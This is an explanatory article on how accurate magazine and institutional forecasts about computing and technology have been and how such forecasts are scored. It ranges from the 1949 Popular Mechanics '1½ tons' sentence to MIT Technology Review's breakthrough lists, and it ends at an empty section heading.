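# Magazine Forecasts of Computing and AI: Their Accuracy and Their Effect on Expectations

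## What a magazine forecast is and how to judge one

A magazine forecast is a statement about a future technology or its effects, published in a periodical for general or broadly technical readers. It may come from a staff journalist or from an expert whom the editors invited or interviewed. Magazines have published forecasts about computers since the first electronic machines appeared in the 1940s. Some forecasters predicted machines that never arrived, and others wrongly said that a machine was impossible or would take longer to arrive than it did. People still quote both kinds of forecast, mostly for amusement but also as evidence that nobody can foresee technology.

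### Periodicals and forms of forecast

Popular-science monthlies such as Popular Mechanics, Popular Science and Scientific American explain inventions to hobbyists and curious readers, and New Scientist, a British weekly, covers similar ground. Technology magazines have narrower readerships. Byte served people who built and programmed small computers, Wired covered the business and culture of the internet in the 1990s, and MIT Technology Review belongs to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Newsweeklies such as Time occasionally ran essays on the future alongside their political coverage. Business and family magazines also ran such pieces. Fortune published Louis Ridenour's *Mechanical Brains* in May 1949, and The Saturday Evening Post introduced the new machines to a family audience in *You're Not Very Smart After All* in February 1950.

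A forecast is easiest to check when it gives a date. Scientific American's *The Future*, a selection from the magazine's archive, includes a January 1918 article whose writer predicted that foot brakes would disappear from all but cheap cars in "two or three years". The writer also predicted, without giving a date, a car with no driver's seat that someone would steer using a finger lever on a control board in their lap.

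In an annual list, such as MIT Technology Review's, editors name several technologies at once. Popular Mechanics printed a one-time list in 2012, with 110 predictions for the next 110 years, after giving a panel of experts a 41-question survey. A scenario describes a whole future way of life. In Popular Mechanics in 1950, the science writer Waldemar Kaempffert imagined a home in the year 2000 where the housewife cleans by hosing down the furniture.

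A denial is a forecast that something will not happen. A Popular Science article of May 1967, reproduced in the blog post *How Good Are Expert Predictions?* (2007), recalled the old idea of a small, cheap household computer and dismissed it: "Now we know it won't be like that at all." The writer reasoned that households would share time on a large machine because bigger computers made each computation cheaper.

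Forecasters sometimes had something to sell. In June 1930 the president of the Detroit Aircraft Corporation, which collapsed in 1931, told Scientific American's readers that about 180 companies owned planes and that the number would reach "many hundred" by the end of the year.

### What scoring requires

A hit rate is the share of scored forecasts that came true. Calculating one requires clear claims, dates, a stated scoring rule and a full set of forecasts, and magazines rarely supply all of these.

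Vagueness is the most common obstacle to judging a forecast. Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) studied old forecasting exercises in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found many statements too imprecise to judge. One 1983 forecast was that "large corporate farms" under absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000. It gave no size for "large" or figure for "significant", so two honest scorers could reach opposite verdicts. Some vague statements can still be judged because every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict.

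When forecasts have no dates, their hit rate depends partly on how long the scorer waits. A forecast that cars will steer themselves can come true in any later year, but it can never be finally proved wrong. The reverse is true of a forecast that something will never happen, such as small computers entering the home. As time passes, undated promises therefore tend to become hits and undated denials tend to become misses.

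When a forecast gives a date, the scorer still has to decide how large an error to accept. One possible rule allows an error of 30% of the horizon, which is the time between publication and the forecast date. If a writer in 1950 expected an event in 1970, the horizon is twenty years and the rule accepts any year from 1964 to 1976. The 1918 forecast about foot brakes had a horizon of three years at most, so the same rule allows an error of about eleven months. That forecast missed by far more, since foot brakes are still in use a century later.

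Without a scoring rule, the verdict on a forecast depends on who judges it. Jim Meigs, then editor-in-chief of Popular Mechanics, credited Kaempffert's 1950 article with "remarkable prescience", citing interstate highways, automated factories, weather-forecasting supercomputers and something like the CAT scan, though he admitted misses such as the family helicopter. A University of Houston essay on the same article describes Kaempffert as "wrong so much more than he was right". Even the weather computers, which Meigs counted as a hit, are treated in the Houston essay as a clue to why predictions fail, because Kaempffert saw no other use for the new machines.

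Claims about what is possible are even harder to judge. In 1950 Popular Mechanics quoted the physicist Irving Langmuir, who saw "no fundamental reason" why people could not travel through a vacuum tube at 2,000 to 5,000 miles an hour. Wang, in *Technological predictions*, saw this as an early version of the Hyperloop, a later proposal to carry passengers in capsules through low-pressure tubes. Turchin, in *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future*, called it perhaps the saddest forecast of the lot, because the United States still lacks even the fast trains that other countries have. But Langmuir said only that physics permits such travel, so he was not wrong just because nobody has built the railway.

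A perfect score may mean little if the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser points out that old forecasts seldom come with a numerical confidence level, or with a simple baseline that would show how hard they were to get right. For example, a columnist who predicted every January that the year's new computers would be faster than the previous year's would almost always be right but would tell readers nothing new.

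The last requirement is to assess every forecast in a defined body, or a random sample of them. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel assessed all 100 innovations in a 1967 book on the year 2000. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also assessed how much interpretation their forecasts needed before scoring.

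### Why famous blunders give no hit rate

Futurismic's *Top 87 Bad Predictions About the Future* (2007) links to a collection of predictions that the site calls "Just Plain Wrong". Such a list has a hit rate of zero because the compiler included only failures. If a magazine printed 1,000 forecasts, a compiler could find 87 failures whether 900 or only 100 had come true, and the two lists might look the same. Picking forecasts because they were famously wrong or strikingly right causes this distortion, which is called selection bias. Muehlhauser found it on both sides of the argument about long-range forecasting, where most of the cases he had seen were "purely anecdotal" and each side listed the examples that suited it.

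Compilers also copy from one another, which spreads errors. The sources of the University of Notre Dame's *Bad Tech Predictions* include earlier collections such as "Top 30 Failed Technology Predictions". Perhaps the best-known entry has Thomas Watson, chairman of IBM, saying in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". Gizmodo's *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake* reports that nobody has produced solid evidence he said it. Sweeney (2017), in *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers*, finds that the quotation likely originated in a stockholders' meeting where Thomas Watson Jr. described a sales tour for the IBM 701. IBM had expected five orders from 20 potential customers and got 18. A quotation used as an example of failing to foresee demand may therefore come from a report that demand was more than three times what IBM expected.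 Scientific American repeated the 1943 version in its own list of worst predictions.

Other entries are real quotations taken out of context. Time did print in February 1966 that remote shopping "will flop". Gizmodo quotes the surrounding passage, which first describes a housewife inspecting grapefruit by video phone and then says that some sceptics among the futurists predict failure. The article as a whole was enthusiastic about technology. A scorer has to decide whether Time printed one forecast about remote shopping or two opposite ones.

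A few supposed magazine forecasts were never forecasts. A widely shared picture, supposedly from a 1954 issue of Popular Mechanics, shows a room-sized "home computer" with a steering wheel. Snopes traced it to an online image-editing contest, where someone had altered a photograph of a submarine control console.

Collections of successes suffer from the same bias in reverse, and mixed collections are hardly better. The science-fiction author Gregory Benford compiled the anthology *The Wonderful Future That Never Was* from Popular Mechanics issues of 1903 to 1969. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, it contains "the very best snippets culled from hundreds of articles". It includes both microwave cooking, which according to a 1937 caption "may be common in the home of the future", and the personal helicopter of 1951. Wang read the book and concluded that most predictions from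 before 1950 came true and most later ones did not, apart from those about communications. But Wang also warns that it is a picture book without "systematic rigor", and nobody can tell whether the pattern reflects the magazine's forecasts or Benford's selection.

The magazine judged its own forecasts generously. SFScope's *Popular Mechanics looks at 65 years of predictions* reprints the introduction to an online selection, in which the editors listed among their successes that "our clothes are made of milk", as forecast in 1929. Fibre from milk protein does exist, but the forecast would fail if judged by what most people wear.

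### The computer of 1½ tons

Popular Mechanics also published one of the most quoted blunders in computing. George Mason University's *Poor Predictions about Technology* quotes the 1949 forecast as "Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons".

The original sentence, as Meigs quoted it from the March 1949 issue, said that "where a calculator like ENIAC today is equipped with 18 ...", "computers in the future may have only 1000 vacuum tubes" and weigh "perhaps" 1½ tons. ENIAC was the US Army's electronic machine for calculating artillery tables. The forecast described an eighteenfold cut in tubes and a twentyfold cut in weight, in an article that Meigs calls a solid overview of an infant technology. Such measures were ordinary for the time. Popular Science (2002) describes the number of tubes and the total mileage of wiring as standard details in its 1940s coverage.

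Later versions of the sentence lost some of its qualifiers and context. Futurismic's version omits "perhaps". George Mason's omits ENIAC and the tubes, so a prediction that computers would shrink sounds like a prediction that they would stay heavy. TechRadar's changes "may" to "will".

A scorer can't apply the 30% rule to this sentence, because "in the future" is not a date. But the scorer could read it as a forecast that somebody would sell a computer of 1½ tons or less within ten years. On that reading the forecast was right, since "may" requires only one such machine. Meigs's test case is the IBM 608, which he calls the first fully transistorized computer. It reached the market in late 1957, less than nine years after the article, and he gives its weight as 1.2 tons.

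The 608 matched the forecast's weight, but it used more than 3,000 transistors and no vacuum tubes. The writer had not foreseen that change, although Bell Laboratories had announced the transistor the year before. Columbia University's *The IBM 604 Electronic Calculating Punch* describes a 1948 predecessor that had 1,100 tubes and weighed 1,949 pounds, just under one short ton. IBM placed more than 5,000 of them. If any electronic calculator counts, a machine with close to the predicted number of tubes had already met the forecast before Popular Mechanics printed it. A scorer who wants a machine of roughly ENIAC's speed has more reason to choose the 608, which performed 4,500 additions a second against ENIAC's 5,000, although its plugboard held only 80 program steps. A scorer who takes "computers" to mean all of them, or the large ones, will record a miss, because IBM's 7080 of 1961 used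 transistors and still weighed almost ten tons.

No version of the sentence sets a minimum weight for computers. Even the clipped wording, "no more than 1.5 tons", sets a maximum, which a pocket telephone easily meets. People who laugh at the sentence usually take it to mean that no computer could ever weigh less than 1½ tons. That claim would have been false on the day the sentence appeared, since the 604 weighed less, and by October 1951 Science News' *100 Lb. Electronic Brain to Control Automatic Factory* (1951) was announcing something far lighter. TechRadar noticed that the sentence sets a maximum and conceded that the prediction was "for the most part, spot-on", but gave the Jaguar supercomputer, at almost 200 tons, as an exception. As a prediction that weight would fall at least twentyfold, the forecast was easily correct.

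Later readers who mock the forecast are applying it to the year 2000, a date the writer did not mention. It fails badly as a picture of that year, when a laptop weighed six or seven pounds, several hundred times less than 1½ tons. The article did not mention the integrated circuit, which made such a machine possible. Meigs was defending his own magazine when he called the piece "a respectable piece of prognostication", but the arithmetic supports him for the 1950s. The Centre for Computing History's *Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons* calls the sentence both a "now famous mis-prediction" and "perfectly rational at the time".

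### Accuracy, belief and action

The weight of the 608 is enough to establish whether the forecast was accurate, but it takes separate evidence to show whether anyone in 1949 believed it, or whether an engineer, a buyer or an investor acted differently after reading it.

Finding out whether readers believed a forecast requires surveys, experiments or, failing those, people's memories. Turchin recalls being convinced, as a child in the 1960s, that personal flying transport would arrive "real soon now", as Popular Mechanics had advertised with its helicopter. But Turchin was also an avid reader of science fiction at the time, so that belief can't be attributed to the magazines alone. Turchin supposes that microwave cooking "must have looked completely ridiculous back in 1937". If so, readers may have believed the failed forecast about personal helicopters and dismissed the correct one about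 microwave cooking.

When people act on a forecast, they leave evidence in budgets, letters and citations, and their actions can affect its accuracy score. They may help bring about what the forecast describes, which makes it self-fulfilling, or they may prevent it. Vanston, a forecasting consultant, argues in *Better Forecasts* that the best forecasts often never come true, because decision makers who heeded them prevented the outcome. A scorer would have to mark such a warning as a miss.

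## How often technology forecasts come true: studies that score large sets

Researchers have been scoring large sets of technology forecasts since the 1970s. Most of the forecasts came from books, government reports and surveys of experts, and only a few from magazines. The results still help in judging magazines, because they show how often forecasts came true when they were not chosen for being funny.

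### American predictions, 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. This count is generous because it includes changes still in progress, so the share that had fully come true by 1976 was presumably lower.

Forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to their general technical expertise, and knowing the particular field made no difference. If the same held for magazines, an editor who commissioned a famous engineer to write about the future probably did not get a more accurate forecast.

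Wise also looked at predictions that things would stay as they were, and found them neither significantly more nor significantly less accurate than predictions of change. The clearest difference was that Americans predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. This casts doubt on articles like Kaempffert's from 1950, which was mostly about how a family would live with its new equipment. But Wise's result describes American predictors in general, so it can't be used as an accuracy rate for magazines.

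### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The most closely studied list of technology forecasts appears in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute in 1961. He and Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

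Richard Albright had a panel score the whole list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* Muehlhauser (2016) describes the panel's method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had materialised, 2 for a good one that had materialised, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong, and 5 for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

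Under that threshold, one dissenting judge could make a forecast fail. If seven judges gave it a 2, meaning they thought it had come true, and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. To pass, it needed at least one judge to find it remarkable as well as correct. The scale therefore combines whether the thing happened with how impressive it was to have foreseen it.

The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, and another was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. The judges agreed most about plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any new exercise class would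 satisfy.

Albright also sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields, among them defence, materials, health and aerospace. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports 50% or less for every other field.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better than 45%. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found to call each innovation highly likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker and decided that they probably did not. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If these were less likely than the hundred innovations on the first list, Kahn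 and Wiener must have put each of the hundred above 83%. On this reading they were very overconfident, although they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### Government and institutional forecasts

Two other studies came from The Tauri Group, a consultancy later called Bryce Space and Technology. The first, by Fye and colleagues, grew out of an analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. They tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they had short rather than long horizons.

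They also assessed separately whether forecast events happened and when, which a single hit rate does not show. Experts made the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the timing. An expert in a magazine might therefore be right that something is coming but badly wrong about the date. Forecast dates were too early about as often as they were too late, contrary to the common belief that forecasters always expect the future too soon.

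The second study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), is larger and has a clearer rule. It covers forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA, RAND and the Club of Rome. None of the documents was a magazine. The forecasts' subjects ranged from population and energy to spacecraft. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts, judged 761 clear enough to assess, and established what had happened for 435.

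Mullins applied the 30% rule in both directions, so a forecast failed if the event came too early as well as too late. If someone in 1970 forecast a machine for 2000 and it appeared in 1985, the forecast counts as a failure, just as if the machine had never appeared. Under this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Technology forecasts succeeded about as often, at 47 of 128, but only 17 of the 91 forecasts about the economy did. Mullins also scored 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, and 12 of those succeeded.

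The 35% hit rate excludes the 326 forecasts that the analysts could not verify. If all of those failed, the hit rate for the full 761 would be 20%, and if all succeeded, it would be 63%. Neither extreme is likely, but there is no particular reason to think that easily checked forecasts are as accurate as the rest.

Mullins also compared forecasting methods. The table leaves out two of them, which had fewer than ten forecasts each.

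| Method | Hit rate | Documents | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 48% | 3 | 38 of 80 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 41% | 1 | 15 of 37 |
| Models | 38% | 5 | 41 of 109 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 30% | 4 | 40 of 133 |
| Expert opinion | 16% | 1 | 10 of 61 |

Magazine forecasts mostly resemble those in the bottom two rows, since magazines tend to ask experts or describe scenes from future life. Applying the 16% to them would be rash, however, because that figure comes from a single 1964 RAND report that included some peculiar forecasts. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, though the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The low score may be due more to that report than to the method of asking experts.

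Mullins found that the hit rate barely changed with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so this does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that forecasts are more accurate at shorter horizons. The scoring rule also allows more error at longer horizons, three years on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one, so the hit rate would stay steady if errors grew in proportion to the horizon.

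### Why computing was easier to forecast

Albright attributed the 80% for computers and communication to trends that anyone could see in 1967. The devices were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Lower costs let more people experiment with them, the experiments produced new uses, and the new uses funded further improvement. A forecaster could extend the trend and ask what would become affordable. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years, for example, a machine that costs $1 million today will cost about $1,000 in twenty years. Someone who trusts the trend can predict a computer in the home without knowing how engineers will build it.

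Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, attacked technology forecasting in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, but he conceded that computing was the one industry where "dazzling predictions" had consistently come true. In a passage reproduced in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, he argued that the speed of change mattered less than its consistency. He wrote that prices fell and performance rose year after year, so even boastful forecasts came true. In 1962 John Mauchly, one of the inventors of ENIAC, said that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s. Schnaars, writing when laptops were new, called this "amazingly accurate" and added that such forecasts were not unusual in the 1960s.

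The picture telephone, by contrast, fell short of its forecasts. AT&T had worked on it since at least the 1930s, and forecasters expected 100,000 in use by 1975. A 1969 study for the company predicted three million by 1985. The device worked, but at that price customers decided they did not need to see the person they were calling. *What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply* suggests that computing succeeded because it had so many uses. Many companies stood to gain from better chips and could use them without persuading the public to change its habits, whereas the picture telephone depended on what one company's customers wanted. People eventually took up video calls as a small addition to computers and phones they already owned.

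Fields other than computing also have steady trends. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* reports on researchers at the Santa Fe Institute who compared cost trends in 62 technologies and found progress predictable in many sectors, including aeronautics. But cost trends don't directly show what people will buy, and magazines usually write about things people might buy.

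Moore's law, named after the chip maker Gordon Moore, began in 1965 as a forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Ten years later Moore changed this to a doubling every two years, and the popular press later settled on 18 months (Mollick 2006). Over a decade, the first version gives growth of about a thousandfold, the second 32-fold and the third about a hundredfold. Mollick argues that these revisions made the law seem accurate. The choice of measure matters too. Manufacturers went on adding transistors after the early 2000s, but clock speeds levelled off because faster chips produced more heat than they could withstand, so a forecaster who had extended the trend in clock speeds would have been wrong.

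Another explanation for the 80% is that some of the computing forecasts were easy. Kahn and Wiener predicted "pervasive business use of computers" in 1967, when computers were already a commercial success. In *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, Schnaars and Carvalho (2004) reviewed what people had published about computers' prospects between the mid-1940s and 1964, and concluded that experts underestimated computers only before 1950. Expectations soared after that, and the forecasts held up because sales soared too. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but their data did not explain why. Steady trends are probably the main reason, but nobody has measured how much of the advantage would remain if the forecasts in every field were equally hard.

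### Different scorers, different hit rates

The best-known disputed score is that of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who extends exponential trends to nearly everything. People usually repeat the claim that 86% of his predictions were right. That figure comes from a count of 147 predictions, in which 115 (78%) were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. An outside scorer later checked the Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had offered as support for the 86%, and scored it at 7%.

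The two counts may not cover the same predictions, so leniency may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still too wide for either number to be a reliable measure of Kurzweil's accuracy. Some of his predictions are easy to score. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, and this did not happen. The score for many others depends on whether a device that exists somewhere counts as one that people commonly use.

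Smaller disputes over success rates are common. Van de Casteele (2016), in *2015 Technology Predictions*, followed the yearly top-ten list of predictions by Mark Anderson, who runs a technology newsletter. Anderson was credited with a 94% success rate, though it was unclear whether he had claimed it himself. Van de Casteele counted about 60% for the previous year.

*How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009) is more useful because Hines graded his own work and then asked other futurists to grade it too. In the 1990s he had helped write 107 forecasts for 2025. On a five-point scale, he gave them an average of 4.05, while more than a dozen fellow futurists gave them 3.42. The gap was widest in the category "Managing Our World", where Hines gave 4.50 and his colleagues 3.04. They almost agreed on automation and information technology, where his colleagues' scores were slightly higher.

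Hines concluded that futurists were more accurate than people assumed, because 66% of his forecasts were "on track". But most of these had not yet happened when he graded them. The on-track forecasts included towing Antarctic icebergs to water dry regions and fuel cells becoming a predominant form of energy generation, neither of which had happened by the end of 2025. They also included effective machine translation, which did arrive.

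Hines later graded the hundred innovations Kahn and Wiener had forecast, wearing what he called his "tough grading hat," and found that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century, similar to the result from Albright's panel. Another 25% had come close, so a scorer who counted those as correct would report 74% for the same list.

The hit rate depends on which entries are counted as predictions as well as on how they are graded. Besides the hundred likely innovations and 25 less likely ones, Kahn and Wiener listed ten "radical possibilities" and said they did not believe any of these would occur by 2000. If 45 of the hundred came true and none of the other 35 did, a lay scorer who treated all 135 entries as predictions would get a hit rate of 33% instead of 45%. That scorer would also count the ten radical possibilities as misses, although Kahn and Wiener were right that they would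 not occur.

Loose scoring rules raise the success rate. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* summarises a review of H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations*, which found that about 80% of its dozens of predictions were "at least partly" right. Wells was an unusually good forecaster, but counting partly correct predictions would raise almost any forecaster's score.

### What hit rate to expect from a magazine

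A few studies have assessed the forecasts of a single magazine. In one, Edward Cornish took 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue of The Futurist, the magazine of the World Future Society, and marked each one right or wrong thirty years later. According to Hines, he counted 23 hits and 11 misses, or 68% correct. Cornish had edited The Futurist for many years, so he was judging forecasts from his own magazine, which was written largely by and for people interested in forecasting. With only 34 forecasts, the range of uncertainty from chance alone is about 50% to 80%.

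*The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* covers the outlooks that the magazine had published since 1978. In 80% of them, Business Week correctly predicted the general direction of an industry in the coming year. Random guesses would be right about half the time, and always predicting growth might do better. But the magazine's specific forecasts also beat a naive benchmark, on average, in each of the five industries examined. This is good evidence that a magazine can forecast well, at least one year ahead and in a subject that its reporters follow every week, but it reveals little about forecasts of household robots.

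Schnaars's much lower figure also rests partly on press forecasts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, a review of *Megamistakes*, says about 20% of the forecasts proved accurate and lists Newsweek and Business Week among the sources. Most of the forecasts predicted that a market would boom, which is harder than predicting that a device will exist. In 1984, for instance, Business Week reported that most analysts expected fast growth in computerphones, desk telephones with a personal computer inside. Within a year the magazine was asking why nobody had bought them. Some of the failures, including this one, look less foolish now that people carry phones that are also computers, but they were still failures for an investor in 1984.

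It seems reasonable to start by guessing that a third to a half of the specific technology forecasts in old magazines, set a decade or more ahead, came true, since Albright's panel and Mullins's analysts both found rates in that range using quite different rules. The guess should be higher for forecasts that computers would become smaller, faster or cheaper, and lower for forecasts of a mass market or changed family life. It should also be lower if the scorer requires the date to be right. These estimates are drawn by analogy from more careful documents, and popular magazines could well be less accurate.

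Nobody seems to have measured the rate for popular magazines as a class, and the methods of the larger studies help to explain why. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, and her analysts then required every forecast to have a clear time frame and an identifiable method. Much of what magazines print would fail the rigour requirement, and what passed would be their most careful work. There is also no complete list of magazine forecasts to sample from. Elon University has logged early statements about the internet, including some from Wired, in a database built with the Pew research organisation, but one Wired entry from 1995 is filed under "General, Overarching Remarks", and such remarks are hard to mark right or wrong.

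The work would be tedious but possible. To estimate a hit rate near 50% to within five percentage points, a researcher would need about 385 verified forecasts from randomly chosen issues. A researcher who could verify only 57% of forecasts, as Mullins's analysts did, would have to collect about 675. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines a single magazine, MIT Technology Review, which is more manageable.

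## Twenty-five years of MIT Technology Review's breakthrough lists

MIT Technology Review, then called Technology Review, published its first list of ten technologies in January 2001. It skipped 2002 and has printed a list every year since, so the 2026 list was the twenty-fifth and brought the total to 250 picks. Few other magazines have left such a well-defined set of forecasts. The Parliament of Finland (2013) used the lists in a foresight study, which has an appendix on the picks from 2001 to 2012 and the magazine's reasons for choosing them.

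### How the editors choose

The magazine's staff choose the ten technologies on each list. The editor David Rotman said in Digital Trends' *MIT Technology Review predicts the 10 breakthrough technologies of 2020* (2020) that the magazine simply asks its writers and editors for the year's most important advances. Amy Nordrum, the executive editor, described a similar yearly discussion in GBH's *From advanced robots to green steel, here's breakout tech to watch* (2025). For the early lists, the editors also consulted experts in each field. Jason Pontin, the editor in 2013, described the list as "entirely subjective", with no nominations or judges, in MIT Technology Review's *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2013).

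Ten years later the newsroom did have nominees, and the editors turned down more than 50 of them, according to MIT Technology Review (2023). Nordrum wrote an article about five of these. Another executive editor, Niall Firth, discussed the near-misses for the 2025 list at the South by Southwest festival, according to eWeek's *MIT's Top 10 Breakthrough Tech for 2025* (2025). A full list of rejected candidates would let a scorer check whether the editors' choices did better than the technologies they passed over, but nobody seems to have tried this.

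The editors choose technologies for their difficulty and elegance as well as their likely impact. Technology Review's *Hard Problems, Elegant Solutions, Big Impact* (2011) states, "We look first for difficulty," and lists elegance second and a major effect on business and society over the next decade third. One pick that year was homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, which would let companies use cloud services without exposing their secrets. It solved a hard problem elegantly, but neither difficulty nor elegance makes a technology more likely to sell.

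The editors also want the ten technologies to cover the magazine's full range, from computing and energy to biomedicine and materials. This probably lowers the hit rate, since forecasts about computers have tended to be more accurate than forecasts in other fields. They also accept technologies at very different stages. In 2013 Pontin required "some plausible path to widespread use", yet that year's list included memory implants that their inventor had tested only in rats and monkeys.

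### What the lists predict

The magazine has given different time frames for when its picks would have an impact. When the first list came out, Rotman, then deputy editor, said in Fried's *Plastic chips, brain machines* (2000) that the editors wanted technologies that would begin to have a major impact over the next five years. In Technology Review's *10 Emerging Technologies That Will Change Your World* (2004), the editors were "willing to bet" on revolutionary effects, "whether next year or next decade". In *10 Emerging Technologies* (2006), the magazine promised a significant impact "soon".

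In 2013 the editors replaced "emerging" with "breakthrough" in the list's title. Pontin explained that "emerging" was jargon that meant little to most readers. But "breakthrough" also suggests that the hardest work is done.

The claims made for the 2026 list vary. Mat Honan, the editor in chief, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) that the ten were "poised to fundamentally alter the world". Slashdot's *2026's Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) quotes the magazine as also calling them "educated guesses" about what would bring the most change "for better or worse". In the press release from MIT Technology Review (2026), Nordrum described the list as the team's best thinking on what was worth attention "right now". Later events could not disprove Nordrum's claim, because a technology can deserve attention and still fail.

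Some picks are hardly forecasts. *World Changing Technologies in 2021* (Strategic Finance, 2021) counted eight of that year's ten as already here, including messenger RNA vaccines, and called the list "more explanation than prognostication". The other two had expected arrival dates. One was lithium-metal batteries, which were meant to replace lithium-ion batteries and were expected in four years, but ordinary electric cars still ran on lithium-ion batteries at the end of 2025. A hit rate for all 250 picks would therefore combine predictions with reports of existing technology.

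### Funk's count

In 2017 Jeffrey Funk, an independent researcher in Singapore, scored the first four lists (2001 and 2003 to 2005) in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. He judged them by the magazine's 2001 promise that the technologies would soon have a "profound impact on the economy and on how we live and ...". He reasoned that an impact of that size should show up in sales.

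For each of the 40 picks, he searched Google for its name together with "market size" and "sales", and took figures from summaries of market-research reports. Most of the figures are for 2015, and he tried to exclude projections. If a search under one name failed, he tried another, so "power grid control" became "smart grid" and "data mining" became "big data". When a definition was uncertain, he either took the larger figure or dropped the pick.

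| Sales, mostly in 2015 | Picks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 | Data mining |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | 3 | Power grid control, biometrics, distributed storage |
| $5 billion to $10 billion | 2 | Microphotonics, RNA interference |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 6 | Natural language processing, synthetic biology |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7 | Silicon photonics, brain-machine interfaces |
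| Under $100 million | 14 | T-rays, universal memory |
| Too vague to score | 7 | Universal translation, Bayesian machine learning |

Four of the 40 picks, or 10%, had passed $10 billion. Leaving out the seven that Funk could not score raises the share only to 12%.

Funk then searched the business press for large technologies that the editors had missed. He counted only those that had reached the market after 2003 in the form that eventually succeeded and had sales above $10 billion in 2015. He found eight: smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion), the Internet of Things ($130 billion), tablet computers ($60 billion), and social networking, financial technology, e-books and wearable computing (between $14 billion and $24 billion each). He did not claim that the list was complete. He thought these omissions were probably a bigger problem than the small markets for the technologies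 the editors did pick.

### University science and the missing smartphone

Funk blames the editors' sources. People judge a technology's importance partly by how easily it comes to mind, so a small circle of experts will tend to favour whatever they and their colleagues discuss. The one-page entry for each pick named the leading university researchers, so Funk inferred that most of the magazine's experts were academics. Academics earn their reputations by publishing explanations, and Funk thinks this leads them to a "linear model" of innovation, in which a scientific advance comes first and products follow.

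The names of the picks give his argument some support. Glycomics, metabolomics and synthetic biology are research fields, while smartphones and e-books are products. The 2004 list fits his argument less well. Its editors chose a leading researcher to represent each technology, and the first one profiled worked at IBM, although the list also includes Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford.

Funk proposes watching components instead. Processors, memory, displays and internet connections improve quickly and steadily, so a forecaster can ask which products they will soon make affordable. Biometrics became practical when processors were fast enough to analyse fingerprints and voices, and phone apps needed cheap flash memory. All four successful picks and all eight missed technologies fit this account, which resembles Albright's explanation for the accuracy of computing forecasts from 1967.

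But Funk fitted the explanation to winners he already knew. Cheap components also made possible the computerphones of 1984, which hardly anyone bought. He hypothesizes that his method is better and leaves others to test it. He names driverless vehicles, drones and virtual reality as technologies emerging in the way he describes, but he gives no dates or market sizes for them, so his own method can't be used to score them.

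The magazine's stated criteria may explain part of the pattern more simply. If editors look first for difficulty, they will prefer a way of writing an artificial genome to a better telephone, whatever their advisers think of the market. But they described those criteria in 2011, several years after the lists that Funk scored, so we can only guess that they chose the early entries the same way.

### Weaknesses in the test

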